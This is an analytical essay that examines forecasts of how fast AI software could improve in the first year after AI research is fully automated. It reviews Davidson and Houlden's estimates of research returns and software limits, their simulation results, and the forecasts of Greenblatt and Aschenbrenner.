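Davidson and Houlden double 1.4 to 2.8 to convert training efficiency into research labour, because they count a better model as worth more than having twice as many copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of the workforce, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Both figures include half a doubling because the model also takes less compute to run. Davidson and Houlden choose 2, leaning towards the experiments. With 1.7, the chain would have ended at 1.0, and with 2.5, at 1.5.

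The estimate for computer vision also leaves out post-training improvements, such as fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding. These multiply the gains from better training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single technique often improved performance on particular tasks by the same amount as a fivefold increase in training compute. But the gains from post-training may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Davidson and Houlden give no calculation for the factor of 1.45.

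The next two steps allow for the fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate only modestly, from 4 to 3, to account for experiment compute no longer growing. They keep the cut small because the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has not been rising, and because post-training research depends less on such experiments.

Some algorithms work only at large scale, so each increase in hardware may also have made new, easy discoveries possible. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI's study of the compute needed to match AlexNet found a doubling time of 16 months. They attribute the whole gap to OpenAI's fixed target, which excludes gains that appear only at larger scale.

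This is the only downward step based on measurements, but the two studies also differ in their methods and in the years they cover. A fixed target isn't quite the same as fixed hardware, because reaching the target takes less and less compute as methods improve. Davidson and Houlden note that progress at a fixed scale might therefore be slightly faster than OpenAI's figure.

The last step lowers r to account for discoveries that people and weaker AIs will make before full automation. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls linearly to zero as software approaches them. Each order of magnitude of progress then lowers r by 0.17, and they expect three orders of magnitude by 2030. The reduction depends on how much software has improved by the time of full automation rather than on the date, so a company that automated its research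 after only one order of magnitude of further progress would start with an r of about 1.5.

The two upward steps together multiply r by 2.9, and the three downward steps cut it by 70%. The final estimate of 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 only because several large judgements cancel out, so the data on computer vision are weak evidence for it. Applying the same steps to the chess estimate would give 0.7.

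Davidson and Houlden allow for this by using a range from a third of their median to three times it (0.4 to 3.6), with equal probability for each doubling. This puts the chance that r is above 1 at 58%, which they round to 60%. A small drop in the median, from 1.2 to 0.9, would lower this chance to about 45% if the range shifted in proportion.

They also estimate r on the assumption that better software makes AIs cheaper to run but no more capable. They start from 1.4, reduce it to about 1 because running costs fall more slowly than training costs, and raise it to between 1 and 2 for techniques such as distillation and storing numbers at lower precision. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But they leave out the three downward steps, which would lower r to between 0.3 and 0.6. On their own assumptions, then, acceleration depends on AIs becoming better researchers, not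 only more numerous ones.

### Growth in compute

Estimates of r from the number of researchers give people the credit for everything that growing compute contributed. The model shows how large this error could be. When labour and compute both grow steadily, the ratio of software growth to labour growth is

r × [1 + ((1−α)/α) × (growth of compute ÷ growth of labour)]

According to Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025 (1.3 in natural logarithms), and its staff grew 2.3-fold a year (0.85). In logarithms, compute therefore grew about 1.5 times as fast as staff. With α at 0.5, estimating r from researchers alone would then overstate it by a factor of 2.5.

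Davidson and Houlden cut r from 4 to 3 to account for compute, which is much less than the full correction. A second cut, for hardware scale, brings r down to 1.7. Together the two cuts reduce r by a factor of 2.4, which is about right if they only have to correct for compute. But Davidson and Houlden made the second cut because new scales bring new discoveries, which is a separate effect. Making the full correction for compute and also accepting their argument about scale would bring r down to about 0.6. This estimate assumes that compute and labour grew in roughly the same proportion in computer vision as at OpenAI, which nobody has established.

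Ho and Whitfill avoid counting authors by putting both of OpenAI's inputs into the calculation. They weight compute at two thirds and labour at one third, and take training efficiency to have grown at 1.1 a year, or 3-fold:

1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is the return to labour and compute growing together. With compute fixed, only labour's third of it remains, so r is about 0.3.

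Their figure is sensitive to the baseline rate of progress. If efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess once post-training is included, the same calculation would give an r of 0.7 with compute fixed. Also weighting labour and compute equally would raise r to 1.1. The calculation counts only efficiency and leaves out Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for better models, which could double the result.

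Better statistical methods can't do much about this, because separating the effects of labour and compute requires periods when one grew and the other didn't. Erdil and colleagues describe a related problem in US productivity data, where the number of researchers and the level of productivity have a correlation of 0.974. As a result, 66 years of data are about as informative as 3 independent observations for telling λ and β apart. The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate, but only if we assume that researchers caused the growth. The productivity data alone don't rule out that they had no effect.

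AI assistance may now be providing the missing variation by adding labour without faster compute growth. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, extra labour does speed up progress when compute growth stays the same. This episode is evidence about the immediate effect of labour, p, but it is too short to show how quickly discoveries become harder to find.

### Does steady progress imply weak returns?

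Over the past decade or so, the number of AI researchers has multiplied while the measured rate of algorithmic progress has stayed roughly constant. This can look like evidence that extra researchers achieve little. If hundreds of times as many people could only maintain the old pace, a large number of automated researchers might do no better.

But the growth model predicts this pattern, because exponential growth in research labour leads to a constant rate of progress whether r is high or low. Eth and Davidson note the same pattern in the whole economy, where research effort grew exponentially for decades while income per person grew at a slower, fairly steady rate. In the model, progress would accelerate only if the workforce grew faster than exponentially, or for a while after its growth rate had risen.

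Whether returns are weak depends on how much software improved for a given increase in the workforce. In computer vision, the doubling times imply that efficiency improved about 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the number of authors grew about 600-fold, so keeping progress steady took about 600 times as much labour. If AIs had been doing the research, and each gain in efficiency had let the same chips run proportionally more of them, the workforce would have grown 10,000-fold and progress would have accelerated. If efficiency had improved just as steadily but only 100-fold over the decade, the AI workforce would have grown only 100-fold, which is too little to maintain that progress.

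The steady rate is therefore weak evidence about r. It would also occur if researchers made no difference and progress came from growing compute, so it can't show that returns are strong either. Chess is more useful because the amount of testing rose and fell instead of following a smooth curve. A model in which testing affects progress fits the Stockfish data significantly better than one in which it doesn't (p = 0.004), but it predicts the last fifth of the data only slightly better. The better fit could also be misleading if developers ran more tests whenever they had promising ideas.

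Some of the steadiness is also an assumption. For most fields, researchers have only an average rate over several years, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was constant during that time. They consider the evidence for this quite weak, and think reasoning models may have sped up progress.

It is also unclear which researchers to count. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea inspired by work on computer vision, so counting only language researchers misses some of the work behind them. The number of authors in a young field also grows quickly because it starts near zero. A broader count would usually grow more slowly, which would raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill think including academic research would have this effect on their figures for OpenAI, although ideas from academia may be less useful at the scale of the largest models.

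### Far outside the data

Even a perfect estimate of r from the past might not apply after full automation. Jones designed his model for economies whose research workforce and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while forecasters apply it to a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude within months. Ho and Whitfill point out that the model puts no hard limit on parallel work. With enough researchers, it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits what extra research can achieve at any moment, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

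The model also treats a smarter AI as a larger number of ordinary ones. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little, so the two are not interchangeable in general. If intelligence matters much more in research than the number of AIs, r could be higher than any of these estimates. But if research output were measured in intelligence instead of effective compute, it would probably have grown much more slowly in the past, and r would be lower.

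## How far can AI software improve before it reaches a limit?

Any stock of chips can do only so much, however good the software. No program could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist, for example. Forecasters therefore add a ceiling to the growth model, which would otherwise let software improve without limit. In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden place these "effective limits" 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software that first automates AI research, and Greenblatt's median estimate is 12.

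The limit on software improvement caps how much progress is possible in the first year after AI research is fully automated. Greenblatt's median forecast requires about 5.5 orders of magnitude of software improvement, a little under half of the total he expects to be possible before the limit. His 75th percentile forecast requires about 11.5, almost all of that total.

### How a distant ceiling slows progress

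In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the ceiling starts to matter long before software gets there. Each time software doubles, they subtract a constant from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at r₀ and software has covered a fraction x of the distance, counted in orders of magnitude, then

r = r₀ × (1 − x)

Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, at x = 1 − 1/r₀. With the median estimate of 1.2 for r₀, that is only a sixth of the way to the limit. The table shows how many orders of magnitude of progress a company would make before the pace began to fall.

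| r at full automation | Limits 6 orders of magnitude away | 11 away | 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

Davidson and Houlden have no evidence that r declines in a straight line, and they warn that this assumption could be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limits if further gains required enormous experiments. Or they might stay high until software was within one order of magnitude of the ceiling. In that case, an r of 1.2 and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away would allow about 10 orders of magnitude of accelerating progress, compared with 1.8 under a straight-line decline.

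The assumed limit also affects their starting value of r. They lowered it from 1.7 to 1.2 by assuming that software was about 10 orders of magnitude from its limits, but a variant of their simulation that begins before full automation uses a median of 14 orders of magnitude. With that median, r would start at about 1.3.

Capability could have its own limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that, if so, algorithms could keep getting more efficient, even at an accelerating rate, while the models hardly improved. The AI Futures Project's simulations also level off, at what *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls "the limits of intelligence".

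### From the first automated researchers to human learning

Nobody has derived the limits of software from first principles. Davidson and Houlden start from the human brain, which seems to learn with far less computation than AI does. They assume a brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations.

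They then suppose that a company trains the first AI that can fully automate AI research with 10^28 FLOP, and that each operation the AI performs at work is as useful as one in an expert's brain. This AI would work as efficiently as a person but would have needed 10,000 times as much computation to learn. They give a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude around this gap of 4 because both amounts of computation are uncertain.

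The assumption about efficiency at work fits Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation. A company whose chips perform 10^21 operations a second could run the equivalent of a million brains. If it had 1,000 human researchers, it would have 1,000 AI workers for each of them, close to the 900-fold increase in labour that they stipulate.

Greenblatt assumes a training run of 10^29 FLOP, which would make the gap 5 orders of magnitude. He lowers this to about 4 because he expects the resulting AI to be somewhat better than a human expert.

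The less training compute full automation takes, the less room this estimate leaves for improvement afterwards. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. If a company automated its research with a run of 10^26 FLOP, the same reasoning would leave a gap of only 2 orders of magnitude between its AI and human learning, because better software would already have closed the rest.

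### Beyond human learning

Human learning is not the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways a learning system could do better than a person, and guess how much each would help.

| What holds human learning back | Possible gain in efficiency | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data for the brain's size | 10- to 100,000-fold | 1 to 5 |
| Much of the data is irrelevant | 3- to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 |
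| The relevant data is of poor quality | 3- to 300-fold | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Physical constraints on the brain | 3- to 100-fold | 0.5 to 2 |
| Most brains fall short of the best human ones | 3- to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 |
| Evolution did not find the best learning rules | 3- to 30-fold | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| People coordinate slowly, through language | 3- to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 |
| **Total** | | **4 to 14** |

The figure for the brain's shortage of data comes from the Chinchilla study, which found that a language model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it learns. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and count one data point per second, or 10^9 in 30 years. The brain would need two million times as many data points to meet the Chinchilla rule. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the study of returns in chess and computer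 vision, calculated that a model with the right balance of parameters and data could match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

AIs could also learn from better data than humans do. A person training to become an AI researcher spends at most 8 hours a day on focused, relevant learning, while an AI could study all day. Good teachers help people learn much faster, and AIs could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of superhuman work.

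The brain's physical constraints include slow signals between its distant parts. It also can't reuse the same connection strengths in several places, as a Transformer does, and each synapse adjusts using only nearby information. Computer chips have their own constraints, such as how fast they can fetch data from memory, and they lack the brain's advantage of having hardware and software that evolved together.

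The estimate for differences between people assumes that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is worth about 30 IQ points. Davidson and Houlden think that combining the best mutations, and making more changes like them, might add over 100 points, equivalent to roughly 10 times the computation. The brain's learning algorithm has to fit in the genome's roughly 10^9 bits, and AIs could write much longer algorithms. AIs could also coordinate by exchanging their internal activations instead of words.

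The low estimates add up to 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. In their simulation, every value in this range is equally likely, so the median is 11.

Cutting the top of Davidson and Houlden's range also lowers its middle, from 9 orders of magnitude beyond human learning to 7. Greenblatt uses about 9, the midpoint before the cut. If the seven factors were independent, high guesses would partly cancel out low ones, and the total would probably be between 7 and 11 orders of magnitude, centred on 9.

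Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a third estimate, assuming that a future GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train.

| Estimate | Training run | Gap to human learning | Gains beyond it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 10^28 FLOP | 2 to 6 | 4 to 10 | 6 to 16 |
| Greenblatt | 10^29 FLOP | about 4 | about 9 | median 12 |
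| Forethought's note on physical limits | 10^29 FLOP | 5 | 4 to 10 | 9 to 15 |

All three estimates centre on 11 or 12, but they are far from independent. The note takes its range of 4 to 10 from Davidson and Houlden, and Greenblatt borrowed from Davidson's work. The two parts of Greenblatt's estimate add up to 13, slightly more than his stated median.

The same note estimates the limits of computer chips. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At roughly 10 erasures per operation, a chip could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude more than today's chips. Reversible computing might exceed this figure. The limits of chips can still be estimated more firmly than those of software, because the calculation starts from a known law and there is no comparable law for how much a system can learn from a given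 amount of computation.

### More capability, or less compute

An efficiency improvement can let a company build a more capable AI with the same compute, or an equally capable one with less. Greenblatt's limits, and Davidson and Houlden's, apply to gains in capability at a fixed amount of compute. All three expect much closer limits on reducing the compute needed for a fixed capability.

Greenblatt's example starts from software as efficient as human learning, which can train a human-level AI with 10^24 FLOP. He thinks a further 9 orders of magnitude of software progress could make a 10^24 FLOP training run as good as a 10^33 FLOP run would have been before. But he doubts that anyone could train a human-level AI with 10^15 FLOP, which is about as much computation as a brain does in one second.

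The upward limits matter more for the first year, because the company will want to use its chips to build the best AI it can. They are also harder to check. If software improved by 11 orders of magnitude, a run of 10^28 FLOP would match a run of 10^39 FLOP with the old software. Nobody could carry out the larger run, so the estimate assumes that capability would keep rising with compute far beyond anything observed.

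Some of the evidence for the upward limits is about downward gains. Besiroglu's 4.5 orders of magnitude are a saving in compute at the brain's level of performance, and the gap between AI and human learning is the extra compute that AI needs to reach human level. Counting these as upward gains assumes that an improvement is worth about the same in both directions.

That is doubtful, because some of the largest improvements have been worth more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the work of Gundlach and colleagues to estimate that pretraining became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, while compute was growing. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, mostly from the switch to Transformers.

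The dependence of some algorithmic gains on scale could raise or lower the ceiling. A company with a fixed stock of chips would miss the gains that come with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues add that limited compute could keep researchers from discovering such improvements. But a company training at 10^28 FLOP might have access to algorithms that would have been useless at the scales researchers have explored so far. Past progress would then be little help in estimating how many improvements remain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) says that settling the matter would require directly measuring how much capability improves at fixed compute budgets of different sizes, which it leaves for future work.

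### How far to trust the comparison with the brain

A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cautions that the computing power "equivalent" to a brain is not a well-defined quantity. Every tenfold change in the estimate of a brain's computation changes the estimated gap between AI and human learning by the same factor. The report also compares studying the brain to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not the fewest that would do.

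The Chinchilla rule is a doubtful guide to brains. Cutting 10^24 FLOP by 4.5 orders of magnitude leaves about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than it took to train GPT-2. No language model trained with so little compute comes close to a human expert, so brains must get more from their data than language models do. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that a brain might need a completely different balance of size and data. Their argument could still work if extra data would help brains about as much as it helps language models, even though brains start from a higher level.

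It is also unclear how much data a brain receives. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* agrees that people have too little data for the size of their brains, because they don't live long enough to collect more. But it estimates that a child's stream of sights, sounds and other sensations may contain tens of trillions of tokens, as many as the training data of a leading AI model. If a brain received 10^13 data points instead of 10^9, the Chinchilla rule would imply only about a 10-fold gain from more data, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. In the comments, Steven Byrnes objected that people who are blind, or both deaf and blind, are basically as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters. Most of that sensory data may therefore contribute little to intelligence.

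Synapses may not be equivalent to parameters either. A commenter on *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* argued that a brain has trouble training all its synapses because each one learns only from local information. If many synapses hardly learn, the brain has fewer effective parameters, and is less short of data, than its synapse count suggests. We could also count the same gain twice if we credit both more data and a better learning rule with putting those synapses to use.

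Adding the gap between AI and human learning to the gains beyond human learning also assumes that AI can acquire the brain's advantages without giving up its own. AI already has some of the advantages in Davidson and Houlden's list, such as reusing weights and learning from non-local information. If it still needs 10,000 times as much computation as a person, the brain must have other advantages that outweigh these.

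*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that learning from less data may still take a lot of compute, mainly because most known methods use more compute per example. In one technique, a model learns to write new documents related to those in its training set, then trains on the results. This achieved up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original data would have brought, but writing the documents took extra compute. One exception is brief training on synthetic grid patterns before ordinary text, which made models learn 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Byrnes is much more optimistic, and guesses that the right algorithm could train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card.

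Past progress is another reason for caution. Davidson and Houlden cite an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and they don't know of a much larger gain at any fixed level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.8 orders of magnitude. Even the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, 6 orders of magnitude, would be far larger than either of these gains.

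These are downward gains, so they are weak evidence about the upward limits. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* has a better comparison, between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, because the two used similar training compute. Over the five years between them, Epoch AI's rate of 2- to 5-fold a year compounds to 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude, much less than the estimated distance to the limits.

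### Should the range be much wider?

One reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that its model was far more detailed than the evidence for its inputs justified. The reader asked why better learning rules should be worth a 3- to 30-fold improvement rather than 300-fold or 3 million-fold. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer, and the reader found no argument in the paper that did. The reader worried that people would mistake a formal simulation for strong evidence about the size of an intelligence explosion.

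Davidson agreed that this factor was especially ungrounded. He had added it to cover all remaining improvements after a reviewer pointed out that leaving them out would bias the total downward. He got the figures by asking various people to guess how large each gain might be, then having others review the results. He thought the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation assumed, and that a reader might therefore give more probability to very dramatic outcomes. He also thought a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate.

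But he thought the paper did contain some evidence about the limits. It at least showed a calculation for some factors, such as the shortage of data and the differences between people. Ten orders of magnitude was also a lot compared with past gains in machine learning, and more than many technologies had ever achieved. He defended the simulation because it let readers enter their own assumptions and see what followed.

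Another reader added up the high estimates and got 14 orders of magnitude instead of the paper's 12. Davidson corrected the figure but still reduced it to 10. The reader also doubted that even 14 was extreme, because the cost of transistors fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced. For a closer comparison, he estimated that computers could become about 6 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than the brain before reaching Landauer's limit.

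He still thought it reasonable to raise the top of the range for improvement beyond human learning from 10 to 16, though 16 seemed too high to him. When he reran the simulation with 16, the chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of more than ten years rose by about 10 percentage points.

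## How many orders of magnitude do the forecasts give for the first year?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought needs four inputs: the initial speed-up (median 8), the returns to research r (median 1.2), the distance to the effective limits of software (median 11 years of AI progress), and p, the number of times the pace of research doubles when research labour doubles (median 0.3). The core of the program is four lines long, so anyone with a spreadsheet can repeat a run.

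### One run at the median values

The simulation starts on the day AI takes over all the research. Software had been doubling every 3 months and research now goes 8 times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days. After each doubling, the program multiplies the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) and lowers r by a constant. The first multiplier is 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days.

The size of that constant depends on how many doublings fit under the ceiling. The program counts doublings of "software", measured in equivalent parallel workers. Software doubles 4 times in a normal year and provides half of AI progress, so a full year of AI progress is worth 8 software doublings, and an 11-year ceiling is 88 doublings away. The paper is easy to misread as putting that ceiling 44 doublings away, because a footnote converts years into doublings at 4 doublings of effective compute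 a year. At that rate, even the most distant ceiling in the simulation, at 16 years, would leave room for only 64 software doublings, or 8 years of progress, but the paper reports runs with 10 or more years.

With 88 doublings to the ceiling, r falls by 0.0136 each time, and the run goes like this:

| Doublings completed | Days since full automation | r | Length of next doubling | Pace compared with human researchers |
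|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 8.0 times |
| 5 | 53 | 1.13 | 9.8 days | 9.3 times |
| 10 | 100 | 1.06 | 8.9 days | 10.3 times |
| 15 | 144 | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 10.7 times |
| 20 | 187 | 0.93 | 8.9 days | 10.3 times |
| 25 | 233 | 0.86 | 10.0 days | 9.2 times |
| 30 | 287 | 0.79 | 12.3 days | 7.4 times |
| 35 | 356 | 0.72 | 17.0 days | 5.4 times |

Progress accelerates for nearly five months, though only from 8 to 10.7 times the human pace, and then slows. The year produces about 35.5 doublings, and dividing by 8 gives 4.4 years of AI progress. If the ceiling were wrongly placed at 44 doublings, the year would produce 26 doublings, or 3.3 years of progress.

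The paper is slightly inconsistent about how fast effective compute has grown. Its summary gives 10-fold a year, which makes 4.4 years equal to 4.4 orders of magnitude. The paper also uses 4 doublings a year, which is 16-fold growth, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, and at that rate the run gains 5.3 orders of magnitude.

The ceiling greatly affects the result, even though software is still far below it at the end of the year. Without a ceiling, software would become infinitely good within the year. The ceiling also limits the second year to about 11 doublings, or 1.4 years of progress, if the company adds no chips.

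### Drawing the inputs at random

To estimate probabilities, Davidson and Houlden run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The initial speed-up, r and the ceiling are drawn from the ranges described earlier. The value of p is drawn log-uniformly from 0.15 to 0.6, so a value between 0.15 and 0.3 is as likely as one between 0.3 and 0.6.

| AI progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
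|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The two columns are surprisingly close. About 70% of the runs that make three years of progress within a year do so within four months. The runs that make a lot of progress mostly do so because r is high. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, so most of the progress comes quickly. If r is low, a company that has not made three years of progress in the first four months may not make it by the end of the year either.

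The program measures the fastest twelve months of each run, which may not be the first twelve. If the initial speed-up is small and r is large, progress may start slowly and accelerate in the second year. The percentages are therefore slightly too high as forecasts of the first year. In the run that uses the median values, the first year is also the fastest.

A version of the simulation in which the company also has to shorten its training runs as progress accelerates gives almost the same percentages.

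### What if AI takes over gradually?

The main simulation starts at full automation, by which point weaker AIs will already have made some discoveries. It accounts for these only through its inputs, such as an r of 1.2 instead of 1.7. Davidson and Houlden also built a variant that starts earlier, so that the easy discoveries run out within the simulation. At first AI adds only 10% to the normal pace of software progress. The boost then grows steadily for five years, until it reaches the maximum drawn for that run. Because the variant already includes the loss of easy discoveries, they remove the discount on r, which returns to a median of 1.7 with a range from 0.57 to 5.1. They also move the ceiling from 11 to 14 years away, because software starts from a less advanced level.

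In this variant, the chance of at least three years of progress within one year is 59%, about the same as before. The chance of at least ten years rises from 18% to 32%, and the chance of ten years of progress within four months rises from 12% to 24%.

This puzzled one reader, who had expected earlier automation to leave less progress for the first year. In the comments on Forethought's paper, Davidson explained that the variant would be slower with the same inputs, but it came out faster because removing the discounts had a larger effect than adding the gradual build-up. The jump from 18% to 32% therefore mostly shows how much the result depends on r and the ceiling, and is weak evidence about gradual automation.

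The 32% is also a poor forecast for the year after full automation, because in a typical run the fastest year comes earlier, while AI is still taking over the research. At the median inputs, the boost climbs from 1.1 to 8 over the five years and averages about 4.5. Even if r had no effect on the pace, that would produce about 90 software doublings before the boost reached its maximum, out of the 112 that fit under a 14-year ceiling. With r starting at 1.7, software reaches that point sooner, and little progress is left for the year after full automation. The 18%, or something lower, is a better forecast for that year.

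### Greenblatt's distribution

Greenblatt's forecast is a judgement informed by a calculation like Davidson's, and he has not published a simulation behind it. Growth in compute contributes 0.54 orders of magnitude at every point in the distribution, and software progress contributes the rest. Dividing the software portion by the normal 0.66 orders of magnitude a year gives the average pace of software progress as a multiple of the human pace. At the median forecast of 6 orders of magnitude, this is (6 − 0.54) ÷ 0.66 ≈ 8.3.

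| | Total orders of magnitude | From software | Average pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3 times |
| Median | 6 | 5.5 | 8.3 times |
| 75th percentile | 12 | 11.5 | 17 times |

But Greenblatt expects research to start the year at about 15 times the human pace. If it stayed there, software would gain 9.9 orders of magnitude, so his median of 5.5 implies that progress slows considerably during the year. If the pace fell by the same percentage every week, it would end the year at about 4 times the human pace. He expects progress to speed up before it slows, however, which makes the later slowdown sharper. For example, four months at 15 times the human pace would supply 3.3 of the 5.5 orders of magnitude, and research would average only about 5 times the human pace over the remaining eight months.

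Progress slows less in Davidson and Houlden's simulation than in Greenblatt's forecast. Starting the median run at a speed-up of 15, with everything else unchanged, gives 5.8 years of progress, or 6.9 orders of magnitude at Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 a year. That is about 1.5 orders of magnitude more than the software part of his median. Greenblatt says he expects progress to slow as the company approaches the limits or runs out of discoveries that need only experiments that use little compute. The simulation has a ceiling, but compute is a mild constraint throughout, which may explain part of the difference. Another part may be an artefact, because the median outcome doesn't have to match the outcome calculated from the median inputs.

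The two forecasts are still close. Software progress averages 8.9 times the human pace in the run using Davidson and Houlden's medians and 8.3 times in the run using Greenblatt's. Davidson and Houlden give an 18% chance of ten or more years of progress in the first year, and Greenblatt gives 25%. Since Greenblatt borrowed much of his reasoning from Davidson, this agreement should not make anyone much more confident in either forecast.

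Unlike Davidson and Houlden's figures, Greenblatt's include growth in compute. In the comments, Davidson estimated that tripling compute would make the slow later part of a software explosion go two to three times as fast. He thought the total would change less, perhaps from 10 years of progress in a year to 11, because progress slows fairly quickly once r is below 1. As a rough test, he suggested doubling the initial speed-up to represent a doubling of compute. In the median run, that raises the first year from 4.4 to 5.9 years of progress, a larger effect than in his example because software is further from its ceiling. The 5.9 figure is an upper estimate for a doubling spread over the year, because the company would have the extra chips for only part of that time. The chips would also add directly to effective compute.

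Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 in his 2026 essay for Redwood Research, but he didn't change his distribution for the first year after automation. He expects compute growth to begin slowing within about three years, as chip production or investment reaches its limits, so 3.5-fold growth would be optimistic for a year that starts in 2029 or later. He also estimates a median of about 1.75 years between parity in AI research and AI that outperforms the top human experts in every important field of remote work. That interval starts before full automation, so it can't be converted directly into a first-year forecast.

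The date of automation could also affect the forecast. In his earlier essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that early automation and fast progress afterwards tend to go together. If AI moves quickly from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers, capabilities must already be rising fast, and extrapolating that rise gives a larger gain in the next year. By this argument, his shift towards earlier dates should raise the first-year forecast somewhat. But earlier automation would also start from a smaller training run, which would leave less room for progress before software reached its limits, so the net effect is unclear.

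### A decade of algorithms in a year

An earlier forecast reached almost the same number with a shorter argument. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* that automated researchers would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He puts normal algorithmic progress at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so a decade's worth is 5. He writes "5+" and calls even this conservative.

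The forecast depends on algorithmic progress becoming 10 times as fast. Aschenbrenner imagines the equivalent of 100 million human researchers working day and night, compared with a few hundred at a leading company at the time, which would increase research effort roughly a million-fold. He accepts that experiments need compute and that progress would not be a million times as fast, but he finds it hard to believe that such a workforce could not use the same chips 10 times as well. His main reasons are that the AIs could avoid bugs, run small experiments first and predict many results without running anything. As an example of such prediction, he mentions an intern at a leading AI company whose more experienced supervisor kept rejecting proposed experiments because the outcome was already obvious.

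Aschenbrenner's 10-fold speed-up from a million-fold increase in effort is modest compared with the later models. It implies a p of 1/6, or about 0.17, since (10^6)^(1/6) = 10. That is near the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.15 to 0.6. At their median of 0.3, the same increase in effort would speed research up about 63-fold, roughly twice the maximum of 32 that they allow. Aschenbrenner assumes a much larger workforce than they do but less benefit from each addition to it, and these two differences largely cancel.

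He says less about what happens after the jump. Five orders of magnitude requires the AIs to sustain the 10-fold pace for the whole year while discoveries get harder. He thinks the evidence favours acceleration, and that the size of the initial boost would carry progress through a good number of orders of magnitude even if progress does not accelerate. He argues in part that it would be an odd coincidence if a million-fold increase in effort were just enough to keep progress at its old rate. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects no speed-up at all, but it does not show that a 10-fold pace could last twelve months.

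The objection Aschenbrenner found most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading companies if more research effort speeds up progress so much. One obvious reply is that academics lack the companies' chips and can't see their code. But automated researchers would have no more chips than the people they replaced, so someone who expects a large speed-up can rely only on the difference in access to code.

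### The low forecasts

Erdil and Barnett give the lowest prominent forecast, less than one order of magnitude, though it may cover only the period in which progress accelerates.

Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much automation would speed up software progress without a software explosion, assuming that r is below 1 and compute grows at a steady rate. Software then improves faster for two reasons. First, growth in the research workforce depends on growth in compute, which is faster than growth in human hiring and also makes each AI researcher more capable. Second, better software improves the AI researchers, which multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − r) even when the feedback is too weak to cause acceleration. With r at 0.5, this second effect alone doubles the pace.

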